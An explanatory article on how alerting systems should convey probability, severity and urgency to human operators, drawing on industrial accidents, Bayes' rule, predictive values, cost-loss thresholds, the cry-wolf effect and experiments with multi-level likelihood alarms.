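# Communicating probabilistic risk and urgency to the operators of automated systems

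## Automated alerts and what an operator needs from them

An automated alert is a signal from a machine that an event may be happening or coming, such as a bearing wearing out or two aircraft flying towards each other. Power stations, refineries, hospital wards, cockpits and computer networks all use them. In most of these settings a person, the operator, supervises the system and decides how to respond to each alert. Research on alerts comes from human factors (the study of how people work with machines), statistics, decision theory and accident investigations, all of which have to deal with the mistakes that alerting systems make. The operator has to act on a message that may be false, often in a hurry, and the form of the message affects how well the operator decides.

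The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, is the standard example of operators receiving many alarms but little information. Shortly after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to one reactor's steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve had opened to let off pressure. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Part of the core melted. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel". The Commission found that the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant alarms.

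The panel did not give the operators some of the facts they needed. One light showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and they took this to mean that the valve had shut. The instruments displayed the coolant's pressure and temperature, which together meant the water was turning to steam, but no indicator showed this directly. A hot drain pipe was another sign that the valve was open, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the temperature to look for. But the pipe had run at around 200°F in ordinary operation because some valve was always leaking a little, so that temperature was weak evidence of an accident. The shift supervisor attributed that morning's higher readings to leftover heat.

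Better alarms might not have been enough, because the Commission also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the failure to issue new instructions after an engineer warned about a similar earlier accident. But it agreed that a few fairly inexpensive changes to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage.

Similar trouble occurred 43 years later, in a plant with modern screens and ranked alarms. On September 20, 2022, a fire at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two employees. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) reports 3,712 alarms at one control console in the 12 hours around the accident. Industry guidance treats more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes as an "alarm flood", and the console was at or above that rate for almost the whole day. At 6:10 p.m. an alarm, colored to show high priority, sounded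 for a drum that was filling with liquid when it should have held only gas. An operator radioed the crew outside at 6:17, after 55 more alarms had reached the console. The Board thought the flood had probably caused the delay. The day before, the same console had averaged fewer than 10 alarms an hour, so a check on an ordinary day would have revealed little about how it would perform in an emergency.

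*Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), from the oil and gas producers' association IOGP, concludes from Three Mile Island that a plant's safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm. Safety at the Toledo refinery partly did, because the refinery counted the operators' response to the drum alarm among its safeguards. IOGP also describes the 2018 blowout at Pryor Trust, a gas well in Oklahoma, where the day and night drillers had both switched off the entire alarm system. Had it been on, the system would have produced a long series of non-critical alarms in the 14 hours before the blowout.

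Reducing the number of alarms may not improve operators' performance. *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), prepared for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes an experiment in which six two-person crews of professional nuclear operators each completed 16 trials on a full simulator in Norway, with eight different arrangements of the alarms. Filtering removed about half of the alarms in some arrangements and about three quarters in others. The operators clearly preferred the heaviest filtering, but every crew detected and handled the disturbances under every arrangement, and measured performance hardly changed. The researchers attributed this to the good design of all the alarm systems, the plentiful other information in the control room, and changes in how the crews gathered it. With only six crews, the experiment could have missed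 modest effects. Still, its results and the accident at Three Mile Island both suggest that a large number of alarms does most harm when the operator has no other way to find out what is going on.

### The operator's position

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's researchers divide an operator's work into monitoring the plant, detecting disturbances, assessing the situation, planning a response and carrying it out. Alarm systems exist mainly to help with monitoring and detection, because no one can follow thousands of measurements at once. When an alert sounds, the operator has to start on the other three tasks, usually while busy with something else.

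Laboratory studies build this competition for attention into the task. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots simulate flying by using a joystick to hold a cursor on target, while a small display showed other air traffic. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds, and the pilots were told to give flying slightly higher priority than the traffic. In *Not all information is equal* (2019), Du, Huang and Yang made the two tasks compete more directly. Their participants steered a simulated swarm of drones and searched the drones' photographs for a threat, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. Each switch took half a second out of a 10-second trial. Under such conditions, checking an alert takes time away from the other task, so the operator needs some idea of whether the check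 is worthwhile.

The operator may also be unable to check at all. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, consider the person who has no independent information, because everything known about the event arrives through the system. They measure how much such a person contributes with a ratio from information theory:

Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

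Here X is the operator's action and Y is the system's output. H(X), the entropy of the action, measures how uncertain an observer would be about what the operator will do, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the system's output. The ratio is 0 if the operator always does what the system indicates, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the operator acts independently of the system. The ratio measures influence and not skill, so an operator who ignored every alert and tossed a coin would score 1.

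In two laboratory experiments, the ratio predicted people's behavior well except when participants were poor at the task and had a much better system to help them. These participants followed the system less than they should have, keeping a larger share of the decision than their own information justified. An operator in that position has little information besides the message, so its content matters a lot.

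### Four things a risk message can carry

IOGP asks that an alarm give the operator the nature of the problem, its priority and some guidance on the first response. "Priority" is a convenient word, but it runs together several facts that can vary independently. A risk message can carry four of them:

- how likely the event is;
- how severe it would be if it happened;
- how urgent it is, meaning how much the operator loses by acting later, and so how soon action must come;
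- how far the operator can trust the system's estimate.

The urgency of a problem depends on how much harm waiting would do, as well as on the problem's probability. If a filter has a 90% chance of clogging within two months, changing it next week is no worse than changing it now. If a patient's falling blood pressure has a 3% chance of coming from internal bleeding, a nurse should still look at once, because half an hour's delay could be fatal if the patient is bleeding.

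How far an operator should trust an estimate is separate from the probability it gives. Two monitors may both report a 20% chance of a fault, one using several sensors in good order and the other using a single sensor that has begun to drift. The operator has more reason to check the second estimate against another source. A system's confidence is the probability it attaches to a particular piece of its advice being correct.

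Designers and researchers easily confuse a system's confidence that a danger exists with the severity of that danger. Wickens and Colcombe tested a three-level traffic alert, with red for a predicted conflict, amber for a doubtful case and no signal otherwise. They introduce this kind of alert as one that reports the system's confidence, but in their predictions they describe it as giving information about the severity of the threat. In their experiment, the amber signal appeared when the other aircraft would pass at 3 or 4 miles, at the edge of the protected zone. A pilot could reasonably read that as "perhaps a conflict" or as "a mild conflict", and the two readings call for different responses.

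### Hits, misses and predictive values

Most alerting systems start from a continuous quantity, such as a vibration level or an estimated probability, and turn it into a yes or a no. Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, describe the step: the designer picks a threshold, and a lower one means fewer missed events and more alerts in safe conditions. Four outcomes are then possible. In the second of Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, the two-level alert produced these results for 80 aircraft:

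| | Conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 42 hits | 16 false alarms |
| Silence | 4 misses | 18 correct rejections |

The base rate is how often the event occurs in the situations that the system watches, before anyone considers an alert. Here it is 46 conflicts in 80 aircraft, or 58%. Du and colleagues set out the other measures, all of which come from the same four counts:

- The hit rate is the share of real events for which the system gives an alert: 42 of 46, or 91%.
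- The correct rejection rate is the share of event-free cases in which the system stays silent: 18 of 34, or 53%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true: 42 of 58, or 72%.
- The negative predictive value is the share of silent cases in which nothing is wrong: 18 of 22, or 82%.

The hit rate and the correct rejection rate apply when someone already knows whether the event was real, as an engineer does when testing the system afterwards. The operator knows only whether the alert has sounded, and the predictive values give the probability that the alert, or its absence, is correct.

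A base rate of 58% is far higher than most operators encounter. Dangerous events are usually rare, and Wickens and Colcombe point out that a low base rate raises the proportion of false alerts when a system is designed to miss few events. In some air traffic control systems, well over half of the alarms are false. The proportion can be even higher in hospitals. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites false-alert rates of 86% to 99% for clinical monitoring systems, which means a positive predictive value of 1% to 14%.

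The phrase "false alarm rate" has two meanings. In the hospital figures, it means the share of alerts that are false, which for the 80 aircraft would be 16 of 58, or 28%. In signal detection theory, the statistical framework behind the table, it means the share of event-free cases that set off an alert, which is 16 of 34, or 47%.

Some systems report a probability instead of, or alongside, a yes-or-no answer. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 20% of the events given a 20% chance should happen. Good calibration alone does not make a system useful, because a monitor that reported the base rate every day would be well calibrated but would not show its operator which days were riskier.

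### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) separates two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance is acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance is taking no action when it is silent. The distinction is useful because false alarms reduce compliance, while misses reduce reliance. Operators come to ignore alerts that are often false, and once they learn that silence may hide a problem, they go back to checking the raw data.

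Reliance is the harder of the two to notice, because the operator does nothing. The blackout that cut power to some 50 million people in North America on August 14, 2003, shows how it can go wrong. At FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, the software that produced control-room alarms had failed, and the operators received no new alarms after 2:14 p.m. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American grid reliability body NERC, reports that more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the failure. Official investigators found that the operators did not know that three high-voltage lines had gone out of service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* (2003). The absence of alarms is evidence of normal conditions only if the alarm system is working, and these operators had no signal to tell them that it wasn't.

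### An example: the compressor

An invented case puts numbers on an operator's choice. A gas plant runs a large compressor, and a bearing fault develops in 1% of shifts. A monitor measures the bearing's vibration and, in each shift, either gives an alert or stays silent. It has a hit rate of 95% and a correct rejection rate of 95%. (Du and colleagues use the same three percentages for an airport officer whose equipment detects threats in luggage.)

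When the alert sounds, the operator has to decide whether to order a controlled shutdown. A shutdown prevents the bearing from failing, but it costs $20,000 whether or not the fault is real. A failure costs $1,000,000. The operator cannot see the bearing and has the rest of the plant to run.

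## Choosing which probability to report

The maker of the compressor's monitor could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, because it is right in 95% of the shifts with a fault and 95% of the shifts without one. But an operator who has just heard the alert wants to know the chance that the bearing is faulty now. That chance is about 16%, and the easiest way to see why is to count shifts. In 10,000 shifts, a base rate of 1% gives 100 with a fault and 9,900 without:

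| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Silence | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

The monitor catches 95 of the 100 faults. It also sounds in 5% of the fault-free shifts, and there are so many of these that 5% comes to 495. The operator therefore hears 590 alerts, of which 95, or 16%, are true. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the percentages. The vertical bar means "given":

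P(fault | alert) = P(alert | fault) × P(fault) / [P(alert | fault) × P(fault) + P(alert | no fault) × P(no fault)]

= 0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.16

The numerator is the share of all shifts with a true alert, and the denominator is the share with any alert.

The alert is still useful because it raises the estimated chance of a fault from 1% to 16%, while the absence of an alert lowers it to about 0.05%. At 16%, continuing to run the machine would cost an expected $161,000, so the operator should order the $20,000 shutdown. An operator who believed the chance was 95% would also order it, but about five of every six shutdowns would find a healthy bearing, and the operator might soon decide that the monitor was broken.

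The probability that an alert is true depends heavily on the base rate. If faults developed in 10% of shifts, the same monitor's alerts would be true 68% of the time, and if faults developed in 0.1% of shifts, they would be true just under 2% of the time. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes the opposite extreme from the compressor, an alert at a dairy in Israel that sounds when a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Each container runs empty 4.8 times a day, and a sensor fault produces a false alert about once in 810 days per container, so 99.975% of the alerts are true. The operators thought they could judge for themselves whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. Even when an operator is fairly sure that a container still holds milk, the alert is 99.8% likely to be right.

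Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, calls the hit rate and false alarm rate the developer's view of a system, and the predictive values the operator's view. People can confuse the two. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, but physicians sometimes put that figure at 80%.

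A detector with a low predictive value can still be useful. Cazares describes an imaginary cargo scanner whose 590 alarms include only 90 real threats. The alarmed items go through a second, more expensive scanner, which raises 108 alarms, 88 of them true. The predictive value rises from 15% to 81%, but the second scanner misses two more threats. Most of the gain comes from the base rate, which is 1% for the first scanner and 15% for the second. The gain also depends on the second scanner not making errors on the same items as the first.

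### What people do with each figure

Knowing the predictive values might not help operators make better decisions. Du and colleagues tested this with their drone task, in which participants had to turn away from steering to check the photographs for a threat. An automated detector called out "Danger" when it registered a threat. The 60 participants, all university students, each did 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one. A threat was present in 30% of trials.

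One group learned the detector's predictive values, another its overall accuracy (the share of all its indications that were correct), and the third its hit and correct rejection rates. The researchers explained the figures and had each participant work them out from an example until the answer was right. The figures then stayed on the screen. The researchers counted reliance and compliance only when a participant followed the detector without checking the photographs. With the less reliable detector, the results were:

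| Figures disclosed | Values | Reliance | Compliance | Combined score (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative predictive values | 54% and 92% | 84% | 18% | 10.97 |
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 47% | 32% | 10.58 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 87% and 69% | 38% | 33% | 9.93 |

When the detector was silent, it was right 92% of the time. The best policy was probably never to check a silent detector, because checking could gain at most 0.4 points on average, and in a pilot study doing both tasks lowered the steering score by 3.7 points. Du and colleagues instead take 92% as the ideal level of reliance, which is debatable because participants could not tell which silences hid a threat and so had no reason to check exactly 8% of them. Participants who knew the predictive values came closest to both standards. Those who knew the correct rejection rate, 69%, may have read it as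 the chance that silence was safe, which would explain why they checked so often.

The gaps were smaller with the more reliable detector. Reliance was 91% with predictive values, 80% with overall accuracy and 60% with hit and correct rejection rates. The combined scores were 12.22, 12.15 and 11.38, respectively.

Compliance, trust and success at finding threats did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants in every group checked the photographs after most of the less reliable detector's alerts. Some said that steering was boring and they preferred to look. Checking first was also reasonable, because 46% of those alerts were false. The higher combined scores came from better steering, because participants who didn't check the photographs when a detector was silent had more time to steer.

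The experiment is stronger evidence against reporting hit rates than for choosing predictive values over overall accuracy. The groups given predictive values and overall accuracy both scored significantly higher than the hit-rate group, but their combined scores were close. The experiment's 30% event rate also makes overall accuracy look more useful than it would be for rarer events. In the compressor example, a monitor that never sounded would be right in 99% of shifts, compared with 95% for the real monitor. Overall accuracy is therefore nearly useless for judging a particular alert when events are rare.

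There are other reasons for caution. The researchers did not disclose the base rate, which Bayes' rule requires, so the hit-rate group had to estimate it from experience. Participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, but few plant operators get such feedback. The figures were also given as percentages, and people may reason better with counts.

The findings help explain the seemingly contradictory results of earlier experiments, which gave participants different figures. As Du and colleagues recount, Walliser and colleagues found that people supervising four drones did better when they knew the overall accuracy of the drones' target recognition. Wang and colleagues told some participants in a friend-or-foe task how often an "unknown" reading meant an enemy, which improved their trust and reliance. Bagheri and Jamieson disclosed what was in effect a hit rate, as "slightly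 under 100%" or "slightly above 50%", and saw no apparent benefit, though their comparison group came from a previous study. The result from Fletcher and colleagues does not fit this explanation. They displayed the chance that a sonar return was a real target, which is a predictive value, but participants became no better at telling targets from noise.

### The probability for this alert

A system's average predictive value can describe individual alerts poorly. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, had 30 students monitor simulated engines while doing other tasks. In each session the monitor gave 100 alarms, 18 of them true. A second version performed the same overall but used different signals for strong and weak evidence. Its 16 "danger" alarms were true 88% of the time and its 84 "warning" alarms only 5% of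 the time, so the 18% average described neither kind. Participants knew the relevant figures in both versions. When the signals differed, they responded to 80% of the true alarms instead of 56%, and to 27% of the false ones instead of 54%.

Many systems produce a score for each case, but the score is not necessarily a probability. In *Is a score enough?*, Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) argue that radiologists have no common understanding of what an AI program's score means. They propose showing two error rates beside it, calculated from the hospital's own past cases. For a mammogram with a score of 0.2, the radiologist might learn that 98% of scans scoring 0.2 or more were free of cancer, and that 0.24% of scans scoring below 0.2 had cancer. They have not yet tested whether showing these rates helps.

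Even these rates are averages over scans with different scores. Some scans in the group scoring 0.2 or more score much higher, so a patient at exactly 0.2 probably has less than a 2% chance of cancer. With enough past cases, a designer could report how often cancer occurred among patients with very similar scores, and then check that figure's calibration on new patients.

### An hour, a shift or a month

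A probability means little without a period. Suppose that a pump has a 0.1% chance of failing in any hour. If the hourly chance p stays the same, the chance of at least one failure in n hours is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A pump with a 0.1% chance of failing in any given hour has a 1.2% chance of failing during a 12-hour shift and a 51% chance over 30 days. All three figures describe the same risk, but an operator is unlikely to react the same way to "0.1%" and "51%". Multiplying 0.1% by 720 hours gives 72%, which is too high because it counts a month with two failures twice.

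The formula fails when the risk changes over time, as it does with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found that 72% of the sepsis cases in three Massachusetts hospitals began within 12 hours of the patient's arrival. Spreading the risk evenly over the stay would understate it on the first day and overstate it later.

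The choice of period also changes a system's predictive value. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals use, scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it at four health systems. In each, they set a threshold that caught 60% of the patients who developed sepsis, and then asked how often a score above it was followed by sepsis:

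| Health system | Threshold score | Within 4 hours | Within 12 hours | During the whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| Oregon | 29 | 2% | 4% | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 4% | 5% | 14% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 2% | 5% | 24% |

In Oregon, the same alert could accurately report a probability of 2% or 26%. A nurse deciding whether to go to the bedside immediately needs the 2% figure, while a doctor planning the patient's care for the week needs the 26% figure.

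Evaluators can also count patients instead of alerts. At the threshold that Tuttle and colleagues used, 14.5% of the patients whom the model flagged had sepsis, or six false alerts for each true one. When they instead checked whether sepsis followed each hourly score within eight hours, the figure was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The patient count uses only each person's highest score, so it ignores repeated false alerts. Another flaw, described in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026), is that patients who stay longer tend to reach higher peak scores by chance alone, because they have more scores. A clinician responds to alerts one at a time, so the hourly figure is closer to what the clinician experiences.

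False alarm rates need a unit too. The compressor's monitor makes one decision per shift, so a 5% false alarm rate means a false alert about every 20 shifts. The engine monitor in Bustamante and Bliss's experiment also had a 5% rate, but it made a decision every second and gave 82 false alarms in half an hour. Cazares notes that when a system monitors a continuous stream, there may be no natural unit. For a detector that scans a road for buried bombs, the correct rejection rate depends on whether the tester divides the road into metres or centimetres. Reporting false alarms per hour or per kilometre avoids the problem.

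### Which event, in whom, and if nobody acts

Even when the time period is fixed, the event may have several definitions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits and found base rates of 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2%. With thresholds that balanced hits against false alarms, the model's positive predictive value was 11.4% under the most common research definition and 6.8% under the one the US government uses to assess hospitals.

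The figure also has to come from the right population. For rare threats, Cazares suggests testing the detector on a sample in which half the items are dangerous, then using Bayes' rule to calculate the predictive value at a realistic base rate. This assumes that the hit and correct rejection rates stay the same in the new setting. Bernstein and colleagues doubt that they do, and the sepsis results support them. At the same 60% hit rate, the correct rejection rate was 83% in Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth, yet 20% of the patients flagged there had it, compared with 13% in Michigan. Bayes' rule still holds, but each hospital has to use its own hit rate, correct rejection rate and base rate.

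Training data from the wrong population can impair the operator's judgement as well as the system's output. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to decide, with help from an AI model, whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. When the model's training data contained too many dengue cases, participants became worse at telling when to follow its advice, and the model's bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other.

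The probability of a failure depends on what people do after an alert. If a compressor's operator shuts it down after every bearing alert, the bearing will almost never fail after one, and someone who later reads the records could conclude that nearly all the alerts were false. The useful figure is the chance of failure if the compressor keeps running.

In hospitals, treatment may already have begun by the time a model reports a high risk. Dutta and colleagues used a research definition of sepsis that relies partly on orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a model that predicts it is partly predicting what clinicians will do. They repeated the analysis using only scores from before the first order for a lactic acid test, which clinicians often request when they suspect sepsis. The chance that a patient with sepsis had a higher score than one without fell from 89% to 75%. There was no such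 fall when the cutoff was the first blood culture or antibiotic order, so the result depends on which action counts as the start of care.

Before stating a probability, a designer should therefore settle four points:

- **Event:** what exactly would have to happen for the prediction to come true? For the compressor, it is a bearing fault, which an inspection can confirm.
- **Period:** when does the period start and end? The 16% applies to the shift in which the alert sounds.
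- **Population:** which machines or patients, and which alerts, supplied the figure? It should come from compressors like this one, under similar loads, after the same kind of alert.
- **Intervention:** what does the figure assume that people will do? "16% chance of a bearing fault this shift" describes the bearing's present state, while a forecast of failure should add "if the compressor keeps running".

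## Setting the alarm threshold and the number of alert levels

The compressor's operator should shut the machine down after an alert, even though the bearing is probably healthy, because a failure costs 50 times as much as a shutdown. A designer has to compare the same costs when deciding how strong the evidence must be before the system gives an alert. The designer also has to decide whether strong and weak evidence should produce different alerts.

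### The cost-loss threshold

Suppose that an event has probability p, that protecting against it costs C, and that protection would avoid a loss of L. An operator who protects pays C for certain. An operator who does nothing loses L with probability p, which averages p × L. Protection is therefore worthwhile when:

p × L > C, or p > C / L

For the compressor, C is $20,000 and L is $1,000,000, so the threshold is 2%. Although 84% of alerts are false, the 16% chance of a fault when an alert sounds is eight times the threshold.

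L covers only the loss that the action would prevent. If half of the damage had already happened by the time the alert sounded, a shutdown could save only $500,000, and the threshold would rise to 4%. The rule also treats L as fixed, although it may change while the operator waits.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the rule to security operations centers, where analysts decide whether to investigate or close alerts about possible cyberattacks. They write it in terms of the two possible errors:

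threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

This is the same rule. A needless compressor shutdown costs $20,000, and a missed fault costs $980,000 more than a shutdown would have, so the threshold is again 20,000 / (20,000 + 980,000), or 2%.

Chowdhury and Tanvir assume that a missed attack costs 10 times as much as a needless investigation, which gives an alarm threshold of 9.1%. They tested this threshold on recorded network traffic with two detection models. With a 50% threshold, the first model missed 23,693 attacks and raised 12,959 false alarms. Recalibrating the scores and lowering the threshold to 9.1% reduced missed attacks to 2,286 but increased false alarms to 20,396, and the total cost fell by 83%. With the second model, missed attacks fell from 27,400 to 77.

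The study changed the calibration and the threshold together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. It also added a rule that sent uncertain cases, those scoring between 45% and 55%, for investigation, but this could not have made a difference because those scores were already far above the 9.1% threshold. More importantly, no analysts took part. The simulation assumed that someone would investigate every case above the threshold.

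A designer should apply the threshold to the weakest evidence that triggers an alert, and not to the average alert. Suppose that the compressor's vibration readings follow one bell curve when the bearing is healthy and another, equally wide, when it is faulty. The table shows what happens over 10,000 shifts with 100 faults if the operator shuts down after every alert:

| Alert setting | Faults detected | False alerts | Positive predictive value | Total cost |
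|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 495 | 16% | $16.8 million |
| Slightly stricter | 92 | 294 | 24% | $15.7 million |
| Much stricter | 70 | 28 | 71% | $32.0 million |

At the original setting, the weakest readings that trigger an alert indicate only a 1% chance of a fault, so shutting down for them costs more than it saves. The total cost is lowest when the threshold is a 2% chance of a fault, which is very close to the second setting. At the strictest setting, most alerts are correct, but the 30 undetected faults cost $30 million.

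### The cry-wolf effect

These costs assume that the operator acts on every alert, but people often don't when most alerts are false. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after a 1983 book by Breznitz on the psychology of false alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% took an all-or-none approach.

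Matching is a poor strategy for an operator who cannot tell true alerts from false ones. If 75% of alerts are true and both kinds of error are equally serious, an operator who responds to every alert is right 75% of the time, while one who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Matching does much more harm when misses are expensive. If the compressor's operator acted on a random 16% of the 590 alerts at the original setting, only about 15 of the 95 detected faults would lead to a shutdown, and the total cost would rise from $16.8 million to $86.6 million.

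Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, examined a wider range of predictive values. In their first experiment, 56 students did arithmetic to order chemicals for a simulated plant while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. The students decided whether to rework each container but could not inspect it. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. By the second half of the experiment, students responded to about 16% of the alarms in the 10% group and to almost all of them in the 70% and 90% groups.

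People in the same group behaved quite differently. In the three groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 of the 35 participants ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

Ignoring these alarms was often the right choice. Participants gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for either kind of error, which puts the threshold for responding at 50%. A 10% or 30% alarm therefore did not justify a response, and ignoring it left more time for the ordering task. This makes the experiment weak evidence that people would ignore a 30% alarm if a miss were penalized 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. The participants who responded to some 30% alarms and not others are better evidence of poor decision-making, because equal penalties gave them no reason to vary their response.

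Operators may ignore alarms without distrusting them. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) used the same five predictive values and found that participants responded more often when they believed more of the alarms were true. Ratings of trust did not explain this link. Participants trusted the alarm that was right 50% of the time least, and trusted the one that was right 10% of the time somewhat more, perhaps because it was predictably wrong.

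Being able to check an alarm made a much bigger difference. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students could open an image that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on the orders. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. In the 10% and 30% groups, only two of the 32 participants ignored more than half of the alarms in the second half of the experiment. Most of the others checked nearly every alarm, though the great majority of checks found no fault.

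All this checking reduced output. Participants in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Participants were also more willing to risk a false alarm than a miss. Those with the 90% alarm often acted without checking, at a 10% risk of reworking a good container, while those with the 10% alarm nearly always checked, even though ignoring it carried the same risk of error. Participants still checked most alarms in a third experiment, where each check was lengthened to about 14 seconds.

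### Likelihood alarms

Many operators have no quick way to check an alert. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm, which shows operators roughly how strong the evidence is without taking up their time. The simplest version has two thresholds. The system stays silent below the lower one, gives a warning between the two, and gives an alarm above the higher one. If the lower threshold is set where a single threshold used to be, the system detects just as many events as before. Alarms then have a higher predictive value than the original alerts, and warnings have a lower one.

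The level of a likelihood alarm depends on how strong the evidence is. The level of some other graded alerts, such as collision warnings for drivers, depends on how much time is left.

Sorkin and colleagues tested their idea on only four people and found a benefit only when the workload was high. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, ran a larger test with 60 participants and the same kind of simulated plant. Both of their systems gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. These were the results for participants who could not check the containers:

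| System and signal | Positive predictive value | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level system: alarm | 43% | 70% |
| Three-level system: alarm | 88% | 99% |
| Three-level system: warning | 29% | 31% |

Participants with the three-level system responded to fewer alerts overall (47%), but they made fewer wrong decisions and completed more orders. The cry-wolf effect had shifted to the warnings, which were more often correct to ignore.

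Other participants could run a reliable check on the containers. With two alert levels, they checked 92% of the alarms. With three, they checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the alarms, and acted on the other alarms immediately. The extra level saved time, so participants who had it completed more orders, but they made about as many wrong decisions as those with two levels.

Participants in this experiment lost two points for each wrong decision, whether they repaired a good container or let a faulty one through. Under this scoring, they should have ignored both the 29% warning and the 43% alarm, but they responded to the alarm 70% of the time. If the compressor had a 29% warning, however, continuing to run it would carry an expected loss of $290,000, so an operator who ignored the warning to save $20,000 would be making a serious mistake.

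### A fourth level, or a stricter alarm

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared two, three and four levels with 44 students, who could not check the containers. After a practice session, the researchers told the students the true predictive values. The average responses were:

| System | Signal | Number per 100 containers | Positive predictive value | Responses |
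|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Alarm | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Warning | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Upper warning | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Lower warning | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Participants made fewer wrong decisions with three alert levels than with two, and fewer still with four, because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they let through did not differ significantly, and neither did their performance on the orders. The drop in total errors is therefore less impressive for an industry that worries mainly about missed events.

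A perfect decision-maker would have gained nothing from the fourth level. The penalties were equal again, so the 50% warning was exactly at the threshold, and responding to it was no better or worse than ignoring it. The best possible policy would have led to about 17 wrong decisions on the 68 alerts with either three or four levels. If participants chose at random which alerts to respond to within each level, their actual response rates imply about 22 wrong decisions with three levels and 18 with four. The fourth level seems to have helped by making the weakest evidence easy to dismiss.

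Adding alert levels may help only up to a point. In *The more the better?*, Balaud and Manzey (2015) tested 48 people, who made more correct decisions with four or five levels than with three. Five levels were not significantly better than four.

Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that their participants had reduced the four levels to two by treating the lower warning as silence and everything above it as an alarm. If so, a two-level system with a stricter threshold should work as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this with 60 students in *Do we really need more stages?*, comparing the same three systems with a strict two-level system whose alarms were true 69% of the time.

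Participants missed the fewest faulty containers with the strict alarm, even though the system itself failed to detect about 7 of every 30, compared with about 1 for the other systems. They more than compensated by acting on its alarms. They also distinguished good containers from faulty ones best with the strict alarm. With four levels, 10 of the 14 participants ignored almost all of the lower warnings, much as Wiczorek and colleagues had suspected. The three-level system was not significantly better than the original two-level one.

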